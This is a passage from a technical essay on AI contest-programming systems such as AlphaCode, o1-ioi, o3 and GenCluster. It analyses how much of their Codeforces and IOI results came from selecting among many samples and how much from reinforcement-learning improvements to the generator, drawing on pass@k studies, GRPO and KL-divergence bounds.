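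Even under a single rating method, a model's rating depends heavily on which contests are used. Zheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek v3.1 rated 2070 in Division 2 contests and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. They used only two contests from each division, so chance may explain some of this. When they ran another model, MiniMax-M2, three times on the same eight contests, its average rating varied by 349 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes a model that performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems despite eight attempts at each.

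Because the percentile ranks come from only ten or twelve contests, a difference of a few points between systems is weak evidence that one is better. The evidence that AlphaCode 2 improved on AlphaCode is much stronger, because Google DeepMind compared their solve rates on the same 77 problems.

### How much of the rank came from selection

AlphaCode ranked at about the level of the median entrant, and that rank depended heavily on filtering and clustering its samples. So few samples passed even the example tests that ten random picks from the unfiltered pool could have solved at most about 7% of problems on average, or less than one problem every two contests with six problems each. A contestant with that record would finish near the bottom, since AlphaCode placed only in the top 91.2% when it solved one easy problem after four mistakes.

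AlphaCode 2 then reached an estimated 85th percentile with a stronger generator and a similar selector. With only about 100 samples per problem, and little selection beyond running the example tests, it would already have placed near the median. A million samples per problem and the full selector raised it from there to the 85th percentile. Most of the gain in rank over the original system therefore came from increasing the samples from 100 to a million, although this helped so much only because the generator was better.

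## Reinforcement-trained generators: o1, o1-ioi and o3

AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 wrote each program in one pass, without running or revising it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models. Reinforcement learning trains these models to work through a problem step by step in a long chain of thought before giving a final program.

### Several drafts inside one sample

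This kind of RL needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as contest problems with tests. The model writes a chain of thought and a program, and if the program passes, training makes the whole text more likely. Habits that lead to more passes, such as planning before coding, become more common without anyone having to demonstrate them. According to OpenAI, o1 learned this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one isn't working.

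OpenAI also trained o1 to run code. Within a single sample, the model could write a program, check whether it compiled and passed the example tests, and revise it. One sample can therefore contain several drafts, from which the model selects one.

Iyengar's formula for choosing among samples also works for drafts. Suppose 10% of drafts are correct, and the model submits the first draft that passes its own check. The check always accepts a correct draft. A weak check also accepts 20% of wrong drafts, and a strong one accepts 2%.

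| Drafts allowed | No check | Weak check | Strong check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 29% | 40% |
| 20 | 10% | 36% | 78% |

The drafts are equally good in every column, yet the sample's success rate rises from 10% to as much as 78%. A reasoning model's pass@1 therefore already includes some selection, unlike AlphaCode's. The table also doesn't account for the benefit of writing drafts in sequence, where a failed test can show the model what is wrong and the next draft may have a better than 10% chance. AlphaCode generated its samples independently, so a failure in one could not improve another.

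### From 808 to 2724 on Codeforces

In its February 2025 paper on competitive programming, OpenAI rated several models on simulated Codeforces contests, with ten submissions per problem. The baseline was GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training. The o1-ioi system was o1 with further RL on programming problems.

| System | Rating | Percentile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 450 |
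| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 415 |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd | 134 |
| o1-ioi, example-test filter | 2092 | 96th | 285 |
| o1-ioi, full selector | 2214 | 98th | 122 |
| Early o3, no hand-built selector | 2724 | 99.8th | 510 |

The selector raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points in total. The generator stayed the same, so this gain isolates the effect of selection. The 134-point gain from o1 to o1-ioi is a fairly clean measure of further RL, because OpenAI resumed training from o1. Selection therefore raised the rating about three times as much as this extra round of training did. On the Elo curve, a contestant with a 407-point advantage finishes ahead about 91% of the time, and one with a 134-point advantage about 68% of the time.

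In the same table, o1-ioi without the selector is 999 points above GPT-4o, more than twice the gain from selection. Reasoning training probably explains most of that difference, but OpenAI did not say whether the models started from the same pre-trained network.

The example-test filter accounted for 285 of the selector's 407 points. This is surprising, because o1-ioi could run the example tests itself. If it had always kept working until its program passed, a filter using the same tests would have added nothing. Apparently many samples still failed them. A model that hasn't found a passing program must still return an answer, and the filter can replace that answer with a better sample.

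### The selector built for o1-ioi

OpenAI designed the full selector for the 2024 IOI, which o1-ioi entered live under the same limits as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. The selector filtered and grouped programs much as AlphaCode's did, but it worked on subtasks instead of whole problems.

For each subtask, OpenAI removed the text about the other subtasks from the problem statement and sampled 10,000 candidate programs. The model also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and validators that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. It collected 256 inputs per subtask and clustered the candidates by their outputs on these inputs.

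AlphaCode had submitted from the largest cluster first. The new selector instead scored every program by combining a learned estimate of its quality with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the example tests. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each submission the system had already made from it. This penalty stopped one high-scoring but wrong cluster from using up all the attempts. OpenAI tuned the weights by simulating submissions on problems from earlier years.

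The system cycled through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the best program from the best cluster. It stopped submitting to a subtask once it had earned full marks there. If a harder subtask included all the inputs of a solved one, the system discarded any program for the harder subtask whose outputs differed from the accepted program's on the shared inputs.

In "Backspace", for example, suppose the slow program, which tries every pattern of typing and pressing backspace, has earned full marks on a subtask with short strings. Its answers for short strings are then trustworthy. It prints YES when the starting string is "abc" and the target is "a", so the selector can reject any fast program that prints NO for the same input.

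### What the selector left behind at IOI 2024

The IOI results show how many of the points available in the pool the selector obtained. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

| System | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, full selector | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selector | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, longest reasoning | 50 | 395.64 |

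With the selector, o1-ioi reached the 49th percentile, just below a bronze medal. The score of 156 is an average over random choices, and the last two rows come from evaluations outside the live contest.

Each subtask counts the best result from any submission, so the score of 362.14 points with 10,000 submissions approximates perfect selection. Perfect selection would have added 206 points to the score from random choice. The actual selector added 57, or 28% of that, leaving a selection gap of 149 points. The gap may have been somewhat larger, because a pool with 10,000 samples for every subtask would contain more programs than this test submitted.

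o1-ioi missed 387 of the 600 points. A better selector could have gained 149 of these from programs already in the pool, but none of the 10,000 submissions earned the other 238. The system solved only one problem, "Nile", completely. Even perfect selection from the pool would barely have won gold. OpenAI's o3 then scored higher than that with only 50 submissions per problem.

### Checking a fast program against a slow one

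o3 ran its programs on the example tests and revised them. When the examples were not enough, OpenAI found that o3 often wrote a second, brute-force program, which was slower but simpler and so more likely to be right. The model then ran both programs on small inputs and compared the outputs.

In the example OpenAI published, o3 tested its fast solution to a string problem against a slower program. It ran both on random strings of up to four letters, each an "a" or a "b", and found no mismatches between their answers. Human contestants use the same technique, which they call stress testing.

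On "Backspace", this check would expose the wrong rule that prints YES whenever s ends with t. If s is "abb" and t is "a", typing "a" and "b" and then pressing Backspace instead of the final "b" leaves "a". The slow program, which tries every pattern, would therefore print YES, while the wrong rule would print NO. The wrong rule passes the printed examples, but the slow program gives the correct answer for any short string the model chooses, which is the difference between the weak and strong checks in the earlier table.

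A brute-force check can still miss an error if the model has misread the problem, because both programs may contain the same mistake. Testing on short strings also will not show that a program is too slow for long ones.

People designed AlphaCode's selector, which could only keep or reject finished programs. o3 runs the comparison before it finishes a sample, so it can repair a program that fails. OpenAI says that nobody programmed this strategy and that it emerged from RL. RL may only have made the model use stress testing more often, since the technique is standard practice in contests and was probably described in the training data.

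Other researchers have observed or encouraged the same kind of behavior during training. *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the share of attempts in which a model ran code rose sharply during RL. In *RefineRL* (2026), Fu, Zhang and colleagues trained models to run their programs on the example tests and then refine them, and found that the training also improved results in mathematics. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes training a model to check its programs without running them. The model predicts what a program will print and receives a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.

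### What running code is worth

OpenAI later published Codeforces ratings for its open-weight gpt-oss models with and without tools. Tools raised the larger model's rating from 2463 to 2622 and the smaller one's from 2230 to 2516. Both models were strong without running code, so most of their ability did not depend on the kind of check that o3 performed.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* suggests a larger effect. It rated o4-mini-high, a smaller relative of o3, at 2116 with one attempt per problem and no tools. OpenAI had reported 2719 for the model with tools and repeated attempts. With ten attempts but no tools, o4-mini at its medium setting rose from 1793 to 2334, and the paper conjectures that tools explain most of the remaining gap of about 400 points.

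That is probably too high. OpenAI tested o4-mini at its high setting, while the 2334 rating was for the medium setting, and the two studies calculated ratings differently. The gpt-oss figures are a better guide because each compares one model with itself.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* also found that an unusual number of o4-mini-high's programs did not compile. One conjecture is that the model had a compiler available during training, so it had little need to write flawless code the first time. If so, RL trained the generator to work with its checking tools, and its score without them understates what it learned. The generator's contribution would then be harder to separate from the selector's than it was with AlphaCode.

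### How much selection o3 still used

OpenAI concludes from the IOI scores that large-scale RL alone can reach state-of-the-art performance without hand-built selection. The word "alone" is too strong, because o3's Codeforces and IOI results relied on choosing from more than a thousand samples per problem.

On Codeforces, OpenAI drew 1,162 samples per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. An appendix to the paper mentions this function and lists how many samples were correct for each of the 102 problems in 12 contests. From these counts we can work out how other selection methods would have done.

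| Way of choosing from 1,162 samples | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One at random (expected) | 46 | 45% |
| Ten at random (expected) | 62 | 61% |
| Ten by learned ranking (actual) | 73 | 72% |
| Perfect selection | 79 | 77% |

Ten random samples from o3 would have solved 62 problems, or 85% of the number it actually solved. Ten random samples from AlphaCode's unfiltered pool could have solved at most about 7% of problems. So o3 depended far less on its selector than AlphaCode did. On almost half of the problems, more than half of o3's samples were correct, so almost any selection method would have worked on them.

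The ranking still mattered on harder problems. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 samples were correct, and o3's first submission was one of them. A random choice would be correct about once in 200 tries. Of the 73 problems o3 solved, it solved 62 on its first submission, which avoided penalties. OpenAI did not publish a rating for o3 without the ranking, so we cannot say how much the ranking contributed to its rating of 2724.

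The selector chose a correct sample for 73 of the 79 problems that had one, or 92%, compared with at most 72% for AlphaCode. The six it missed each had between one and seven correct samples. The other 23 unsolved problems had no correct samples, and 19 of them were rated 2900 or higher. At this pool size, a better selector could have solved only six more problems, so further progress depended mainly on improving the generator or drawing many more samples. The best human contestants solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

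### Choosing the longest reasoning

For the IOI, OpenAI drew 1,024 samples per problem from o3 and submitted the 50 that used the most compute, which in practice means those with the longest reasoning. This is still a selection rule, though a much simpler one than o1-ioi's. OpenAI did not report the score for 50 random samples from o3, so it is unknown how much the rule helped.

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, tested the rule with the larger gpt-oss model on the 2025 IOI. From a pool of 5,000 samples per subtask, choosing the longest scored 277 points, choosing at random scored 300, and their own selector, GenCluster, scored 447.

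If o3 behaved like gpt-oss, choosing the longest samples did not help it, and its gold-medal score came from the generator. But the comparison with gpt-oss also suggests that a better selector could have raised that score considerably. OpenAI may well be right that RL was enough for gold, but that does not mean selection had become unnecessary.

The result may not carry over to o3, because it comes from a different model and a different year's problems. Length also worked better when it was used only to choose which program represents each cluster. In GenCluster, a language model compares these representatives with one another. GenCluster scored 447 when each representative was the program with the longest reasoning, and 406 when it was chosen at random. A long chain of thought may reflect either careful work or confusion, so the usefulness of length probably depends on what other information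 the selector uses.

Selection can also help reasoning models outside programming. OpenAI found that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics exam with one sample per problem, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 samples.

Developers can also train the generator to do more of this work itself. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a model to write solutions, verify them and refine them over several rounds. With 16 parallel threads of 16 rounds each, and without access to the judge's verdicts, its single final answer was correct as often as perfect selection from 16 samples of the underlying RL model. But it used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, and refinement can produce programs that were in none of the 16 samples, so better selection does not account for all of the gain.

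### What else changed between o1-ioi and o3

The 510-point rise from o1-ioi to o3 does not measure the effect of RL alone either. OpenAI (2025) states that it increased both training compute and reasoning per answer about tenfold when developing o3. The longer reasoning alone could account for part of the gain, since a longer chain of thought leaves room for more drafts and checks. OpenAI did not train a version of o3 with o1-ioi's compute and data, which would have shown how much the other changes contributed.

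At the IOI, OpenAI used a later version of o3, trained on more recent data, than the one it had rated on Codeforces. OpenAI says that the contest took place after the training cut-off and that a search found none of the problems in the training set. It gave o3 each problem whole, whereas it had given o1-ioi one subtask at a time. o3's pool of 1,024 samples was smaller, but o3 may not have used less computing, because each sample could be much longer. OpenAI did not publish the totals.

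OpenAI also evaluated its own models. Only o1-ioi's score of 213 came from a live contest, while the Codeforces ratings and o3's IOI score came from runs on past problems. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) tested o1 independently, along with more than 40 models in total, on the 2024 IOI problems, with 50 samples per subtask and at most 50 submissions per problem. o1 did best and came very close to a bronze medal, but no model won one.

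This is roughly where o1-ioi had finished with extra training, 200 times as many samples and a more elaborate selector. The comparison supports OpenAI's account of how well its models performed in 2024, but it does not prove that the larger pool was wasted, because the public version of o1 may have been better than the version OpenAI used to build o1-ioi. Hugging Face published its results a month before o3's release, so they cannot confirm o3's jump to gold.

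## Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions or only makes them likelier

o3's higher scores came with much more RL, but scores alone can't tell us what RL did to the generator. It may have led the model to programs it could not have written before. Or it may have made common what the earlier model already wrote once in a thousand samples, in which case perfect selection from a large enough pool of the earlier model's programs could have done as well. OpenAI has kept the models needed to check this private, so the evidence comes from smaller open models and mostly from mathematics.

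### Comparing pass@k before and after training

The usual test is to draw many samples from a model before and after RL and compare pass@k. If the trained model leads with one sample but the starting model catches up as k grows, RL mainly made existing solutions likelier. If the trained model stays ahead, RL may have added new ones.

As an invented example, suppose half the problems in a benchmark are easy and half are hard. Before RL, 10% of the model's samples are correct on each easy problem and 1% on each hard one. RL raises the easy rate to 80% but lowers the hard rate to 0.1%.

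| Samples per problem | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Both models can solve every problem, and they differ only in their success rates. But a researcher who stopped at 10 samples might conclude that RL had taught the model new solutions, and one who stopped at 100 might conclude that it had destroyed old ones.

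A language model gives almost every program some chance of appearing, so RL can hardly ever add a solution that was strictly absent, but it can change how many samples are needed to find one. If RL made a program appear once in ten samples instead of once in 10^50, it would have added that program in any useful sense. If the program already appeared once in a million samples, whether RL added it depends on how many samples can be drawn. AlphaCode drew a million samples per problem, while most before-and-after studies stop at a few hundred, so a solution that looks new in such a study may be one that AlphaCode's method would have found before RL.

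### What a group of samples teaches

Much of this research uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that compares several answers to the same problem. The model writes a group of answers, say 16, and a checker gives each one a reward. In the training of Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, a contest-programming model, problems have hundreds of tests on average. A program earns 1 if it passes every test for its problem, and −1 if it prints a wrong answer, runs for more than 15 seconds or uses more than 4 GB of memory on any test.

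GRPO turns the rewards into weights,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is the reward of sample i. Training then moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σ A_i ∇ log P(sample i),

which makes samples with positive weights likelier and those with negative weights less likely. AlphaCode's fine-tuning used gradients of the same kind, but on human programs. In GRPO the programs are the model's own and the weights come from test results. The weights are the same whether a failure earns 0 or −1, because the formula removes the difference in scale.

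| Correct samples out of 16 | Weight of each correct sample | Weight of each wrong sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to weight | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to weight |

A lone success in a group has a large weight, but if every sample fails, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing about that problem from the group's rewards. With a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 contains at least one correct sample about 15% of the time. At 0.1% this falls to 1.6%, and at one in a million to about one group in 62,500.

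RL therefore begins as selection from a small pool. It can go further because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose the model learns from easy problems to check a fast program against a slow one, and this habit raises its success rate on a harder problem from 0.1% to 5%. A group of 16 programs will then include a correct one 56% of the time, so the model starts to learn from the harder problem as well.

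Sharing parameters can also make solutions rarer. For example, two methods might solve a training problem, with the model using one in 10% of its samples and the other in 0.1%. In most groups, the only successes will come from the common method, so training will favour it. This does no harm on that problem, but it may make the model worse at another problem where only the rare method works.

### When the starting model catches up

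Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran the before-and-after test on several open models. In mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They compared each with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO, drawing up to 128 or 1,024 samples per problem, depending on the benchmark.

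The trained models did better with one sample, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and eventually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern in mathematics. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics exam, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning, which left 18 of 30. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of these. The starting model had solved seven of the hardest problems. The researchers could judge its reasoning on six, and on five of those at least one sample reasoned correctly. The trained model had solved six, four of them with correct reasoning. Guessing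 therefore explains some of the successes but probably not most of them.

Code provides better evidence than mathematics, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues used *Code-R1*, a project that trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 2,000 problems from the practice site LeetCode and 10,000 from a larger collection called TACO. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so they were not comparing the trained model with a raw pre-trained one. Yue and colleagues report the same pattern as in mathematics on three code benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming contests.

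For a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, they list the ones each model could solve.

| LiveCodeBench problems | Number |
|---|---|
| Solved by both models | 19 |
| Solved only before RL | 4 |
| Solved only after RL | 1 |

This sample is too small to show that RL lost solutions. If each of the five problems that only one model solved were equally likely to be solved by either, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. But the sample does suggest that RL added few solutions, since the starting model also solved 19 of the 20 problems that the trained model solved.

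Faulty tests might also inflate the starting model's score at large k, because weaker models and larger pools both tend to produce more false positives. They can also harm training. *Code-R1* warns that noisy data can reward wrong programs and confuse the model.

### How much coverage RL removed

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others, so we can follow one model as training continues.

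| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, pass@1 on new problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had fallen by less than a point, or about seven problems. Pass@256 fell much further with longer training, and by step 450 the model solved about 43 fewer new problems than at the start. Part of that loss looks like overfitting, because over the last 150 steps pass@1 rose by 8.9 points on the training problems but by only 1.2 on new ones.

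Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the same data. With 256 samples per problem, three of the six trained models solved as many of the new problems as the starting model, or slightly more. All six solved slightly more than the starting model on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems. At this number of samples, the evidence that RL adds few solutions is stronger than the evidence that it removes many.

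The sampling method may exaggerate the loss. Yue and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which at each step discards the least likely tokens, those that together hold about 5% of the probability. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% before RL and 3% afterwards, with nearly all the rest on one alternative. Nucleus sampling would keep that token for the starting model but discard it for the trained one. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature to restore its variety, it did slightly better at large k but still worse than the starting model, so reduced variety seems to be only part of the cause.

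They also argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the starting model, because the starting model found the trained model's answers highly predictable. Their measure was perplexity,

exp(−average log-probability per token),

which is low when a model gives high probability to each token in turn. This is weak evidence, and not only because it comes from two AIME problems. An average over tokens can hide one decisive step. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1% compared with a certain one, yet that token could make the whole solution thousands of times rarer.

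The pass@k test can detect larger changes, such as those from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It scored well above its starting model at every k they tried. DeepSeek had used RL to train R1, so the small model's new reasoning may still come partly from RL.

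### Training at the edge of what a model can solve

Cai and colleagues tried to overcome groups in which every sample fails. They drew 256 samples for each training problem and sorted the problems by how many samples the model needed to succeed. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to ten problems barely within its reach and ten just outside it, then ran ordinary GRPO on a suitable range of problems. They repeated this process three times.

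They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MATH500 and two years of the AIME. Ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points compared with the starting models, while the new method raised it by 9.8. With 256 samples per problem, the five starting models had failed on 538 problems in total. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

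This shows that training that includes RL can help a model solve more problems within a fixed number of samples. It doesn't show that RL alone can do this, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found. There were few worked examples, but each was close to the limit of what the model could do, where a little help may matter most.

The starting scores are also oddly low. A model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one sample and only 16.7% with 256. Perhaps the prompt or a length limit lowered its scores. If so, some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer in the required form.

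Such differences in set-up can have large effects on scores. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 17.7% on MATH500 with one sample in Cai and colleagues' tests and 34.5% in Yue and colleagues'. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a newer model, found that the quality and length of the worked examples in a prompt can substantially change a base model's score, and notes that base models often make formatting errors. With hundreds of samples, a model has many chances to get the format right, and the Qwen model's pass@256 scores in the Cai and Yue studies differ by only about 2 points.

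Cai and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, as evidence that longer, carefully controlled RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale RL would do so. Training longer reduced coverage in their experiment, so duration alone is unlikely to be enough.

### Similar scores without training

If RL mainly makes a model favour answers it already finds likely, a different way of sampling might achieve much the same result. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling. If an untrained model gives a complete answer y the probability P(y), power sampling draws answers in proportion to

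P(y)^α,

with α = 4 in their main experiments. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probability separately. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same answer. Opening B has a probability of 60% but leads to three different answers, each with an overall probability of 20%. At a temperature of 1/4, the model chooses B 84% of the time, because B is the more likely opening. Power sampling chooses A 84% of the time, because A leads to the most likely complete answer.

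Computing these probabilities exactly would require considering every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the two versions. It usually keeps the version to which the model assigns the higher overall probability, but sometimes accepts a less likely one to avoid getting stuck. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

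Karan and Du used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to compare this with GRPO training on mathematics problems. The table gives results for one final answer per problem.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| GRPO on mathematics | 74.0% | 56.1% |

On MATH500, a lower temperature alone gave more than half of GRPO's improvement, and power sampling gave 86% of it. With another Qwen model that Karan and Du tested, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1 and matched the starting model at large k, so it avoided the loss of coverage. Power sampling used roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

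The HumanEval result is weaker evidence about RL for programming, because the GRPO model was not trained on code. HumanEval's exercises are also short, so a model's most likely answer has a good chance of being right. On a hard contest problem, a plausible but wrong program may be far more likely than the correct one. If it is ten times as likely, power sampling with α = 4 makes it 10,000 times as likely. RL rewards the correct program instead, if the model writes it often enough during training.

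### The reach of one round of selection

We can also put a number on how far selection moves a generator. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For selection, it is the average over the chosen programs of

ln(probability after selection / probability before selection),

and its unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Suppose a selector ranks n samples perfectly and keeps the best. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the divergence is at most

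ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Earlier papers had used this formula as an exact value. To see where it comes from, place all possible outputs on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that an ordinary sample falls at a uniformly random point u. The best of n samples has density n u^(n−1), and its divergence from the uniform distribution is

∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln(n u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For a million samples this is 12.8 nats, or an average factor of about 370,000. The formula for the selected distribution also implies that no program can become more than n times as likely, so a program with a probability of 10^−12 would have at most one chance in a million of being chosen from a million samples.

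The calculation assumes that no two outputs have the same score. The shift is smaller when many outputs are equally good, as they are when a program either passes or fails. If half of all samples are correct, selection can at most double the probability of each correct program, a shift of at most 0.69 nats however many samples we draw. With a success rate of p, the limit is ln(1/p).

Repeated rounds of selection and training can go further than one. Suppose training made the generator reproduce the distribution of best-of-n choices exactly, and we then chose the best of n samples from the new generator. The chance that the chosen output falls below the original generator's u-quantile would be u^n after one round and u^(n²) after two. R rounds would therefore be equivalent to choosing the best of n^R samples from the original generator, which extends Beirami and colleagues' formula to a case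 they do not treat. With n = 16, five rounds would match choosing the best of about a million samples, and ten rounds would match choosing the best of about a trillion.

Real training falls well short of this. A model that solves a problem once in a million samples will need about a million attempts to find its first correct program, just as AlphaCode would. Repeating the rounds on that problem alone doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to reach that first success. Any reduction has to come from what the model learns on other problems that also applies to this one.

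Small changes to each token's probability can add up over a long answer to a shift that selection from complete samples could not feasibly match. A shift of 12.8 nats spread over 1,000 tokens makes each token only about 1.3% likelier. The same change per token over a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would amount to 128 nats, and selection would need at least 10^55 samples to match it. Much of such a shift might be a change in style that does not raise the success rate, so the divergence does not measure ability.

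### How far selection and RL are alternatives

In one common form of RL, the two have nearly the same goal. The trainer maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, where β sets the price of moving away. As Beirami and colleagues note, the ideal solution is

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward for output y. If correct programs earn 1 and wrong ones 0, this multiplies the odds of a correct program by e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, a success rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes 69%. RL of this kind reweights the starting model's programs, much as selection does. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares them on equal terms, matching RL that may move a distance of Δ nats with a choice from e^Δ samples.

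Reinforcement learning (RL) and selection from many samples differ in the information they use. In a contest, AlphaCode's selector had one or two example tests per problem. RL training uses old problems, so it can check solutions against the full tests, often hundreds per problem. The model's parameters store what it learns, and it can use this in a contest, where the hidden tests are unavailable. RL also does this search once, during training, while a system that relies on selection must sample heavily for every new problem.

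RL can help a great deal by making correct solutions likelier, even if it adds no new ones. In the earlier filtering example, one sample in 100,000 was correct and one wrong sample in 1,000 passed the example tests, so ten random picks from the survivors include a correct solution less than 10% of the time. If RL raises the share of correct samples to one in 1,000, half of the survivors are correct and ten picks include a correct solution 99.9% of the time. Pass@k at a million samples hardly changes, but the share of such problems solved within the submission limit rises about tenfold.

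For that reason, better contest results after RL don't prove that the trained generator passed the selection ceiling of its starting model. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that models trained with modest RL often stay below it, at least at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. We can't infer from them whether the same holds for the far larger RL runs behind o3 and its successors. Those runs may have included enough problems of intermediate difficulty for the model to learn, step by step, to write programs that its starting model would almost never write.

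## Generator and selection in the contest systems of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI kept o3 private, so outsiders could not measure how much of its gold-medal score came from the generator. NVIDIA has since published two systems in enough detail to separate the generator's contribution from the selector's. GenCluster, from October 2025, improves the selector without changing the generator. In September 2026, Ficek and colleagues trained a generator in stages and scored it after each one. Unlike AlphaCode, their system also wrote new programs in response to the judge's scores on earlier ones.

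### Choosing a program and revising one

AlphaCode drew all its samples from one distribution, P(program | problem). A verdict from the judge could end the search, but it could not change the programs. A system that revises puts its earlier attempts and their scores into the prompt, so its next samples come from

P(program | problem, earlier programs, their scores).

The selection ceiling of the first distribution does not apply to the second.

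Suppose a solution needs two ideas, and each appears independently in 1% of samples. Only one sample in 10,000 contains both. If the judge gives partial credit for the first idea, a system can find a program that has it after about 100 samples, then ask the model to build on that program and find the second idea after about 100 more. This total of about 200 samples is the best case, because it assumes that the judge scores every sample and that the model keeps the first idea when it revises.

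In an IOI version of "Backspace", the program that tries every pattern would earn points only for short strings. An ICPC judge would only reject the program, but a model could infer from the IOI subtask scores that it had understood the problem and needed a faster method.

### How far selection alone went

Samadi and colleagues tested GenCluster on the 2025 IOI, using the larger gpt-oss model as the generator. They split the six problems into 39 subtasks and generated up to 5,000 programs for each, or up to 195,000 in total. Like o1-ioi, the system ran the programs on inputs the model had written and grouped programs that produced identical outputs.

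GenCluster's main addition was a tournament in which a language model compares the programs representing the clusters, two at a time. Each cluster plays ten matches against random opponents and is ranked by its number of wins. The system submits programs from the highest-ranked clusters, starting with the hardest subtask, and moves on when it earns full marks. It uses the judge's scores to decide when to stop, but never to rewrite a program.

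The ranking method made a large difference to the scores. All the scores below come from pools of 5,000 samples per subtask, with at most 50 submissions per problem. Gold required 438.3 points out of 600.

| Selector | Score |
|---|---|
| Random programs, no clusters | 300 |
| Largest clusters first | 300 |
| Clusters whose outputs won a majority vote | 314 |
| Tournament, ranked by average score | 441 |
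| Tournament, ranked by wins | 447 |

AlphaCode started with the largest clusters, which Li and colleagues had found worked best. In Samadi and colleagues' tests, this rule did no better than chance. They attribute the result to the difficulty of the problems, since a cluster's size is a poor guide to correctness when the model rarely writes a correct program.

Most of the improvement came from having a language model read the code. This makes the generator and the selector harder to separate than they were in AlphaCode. Training a better generator can also produce a better selector, because if RL teaches a model to spot errors in its own drafts, the model will probably also get better at judging which of two finished programs is better.

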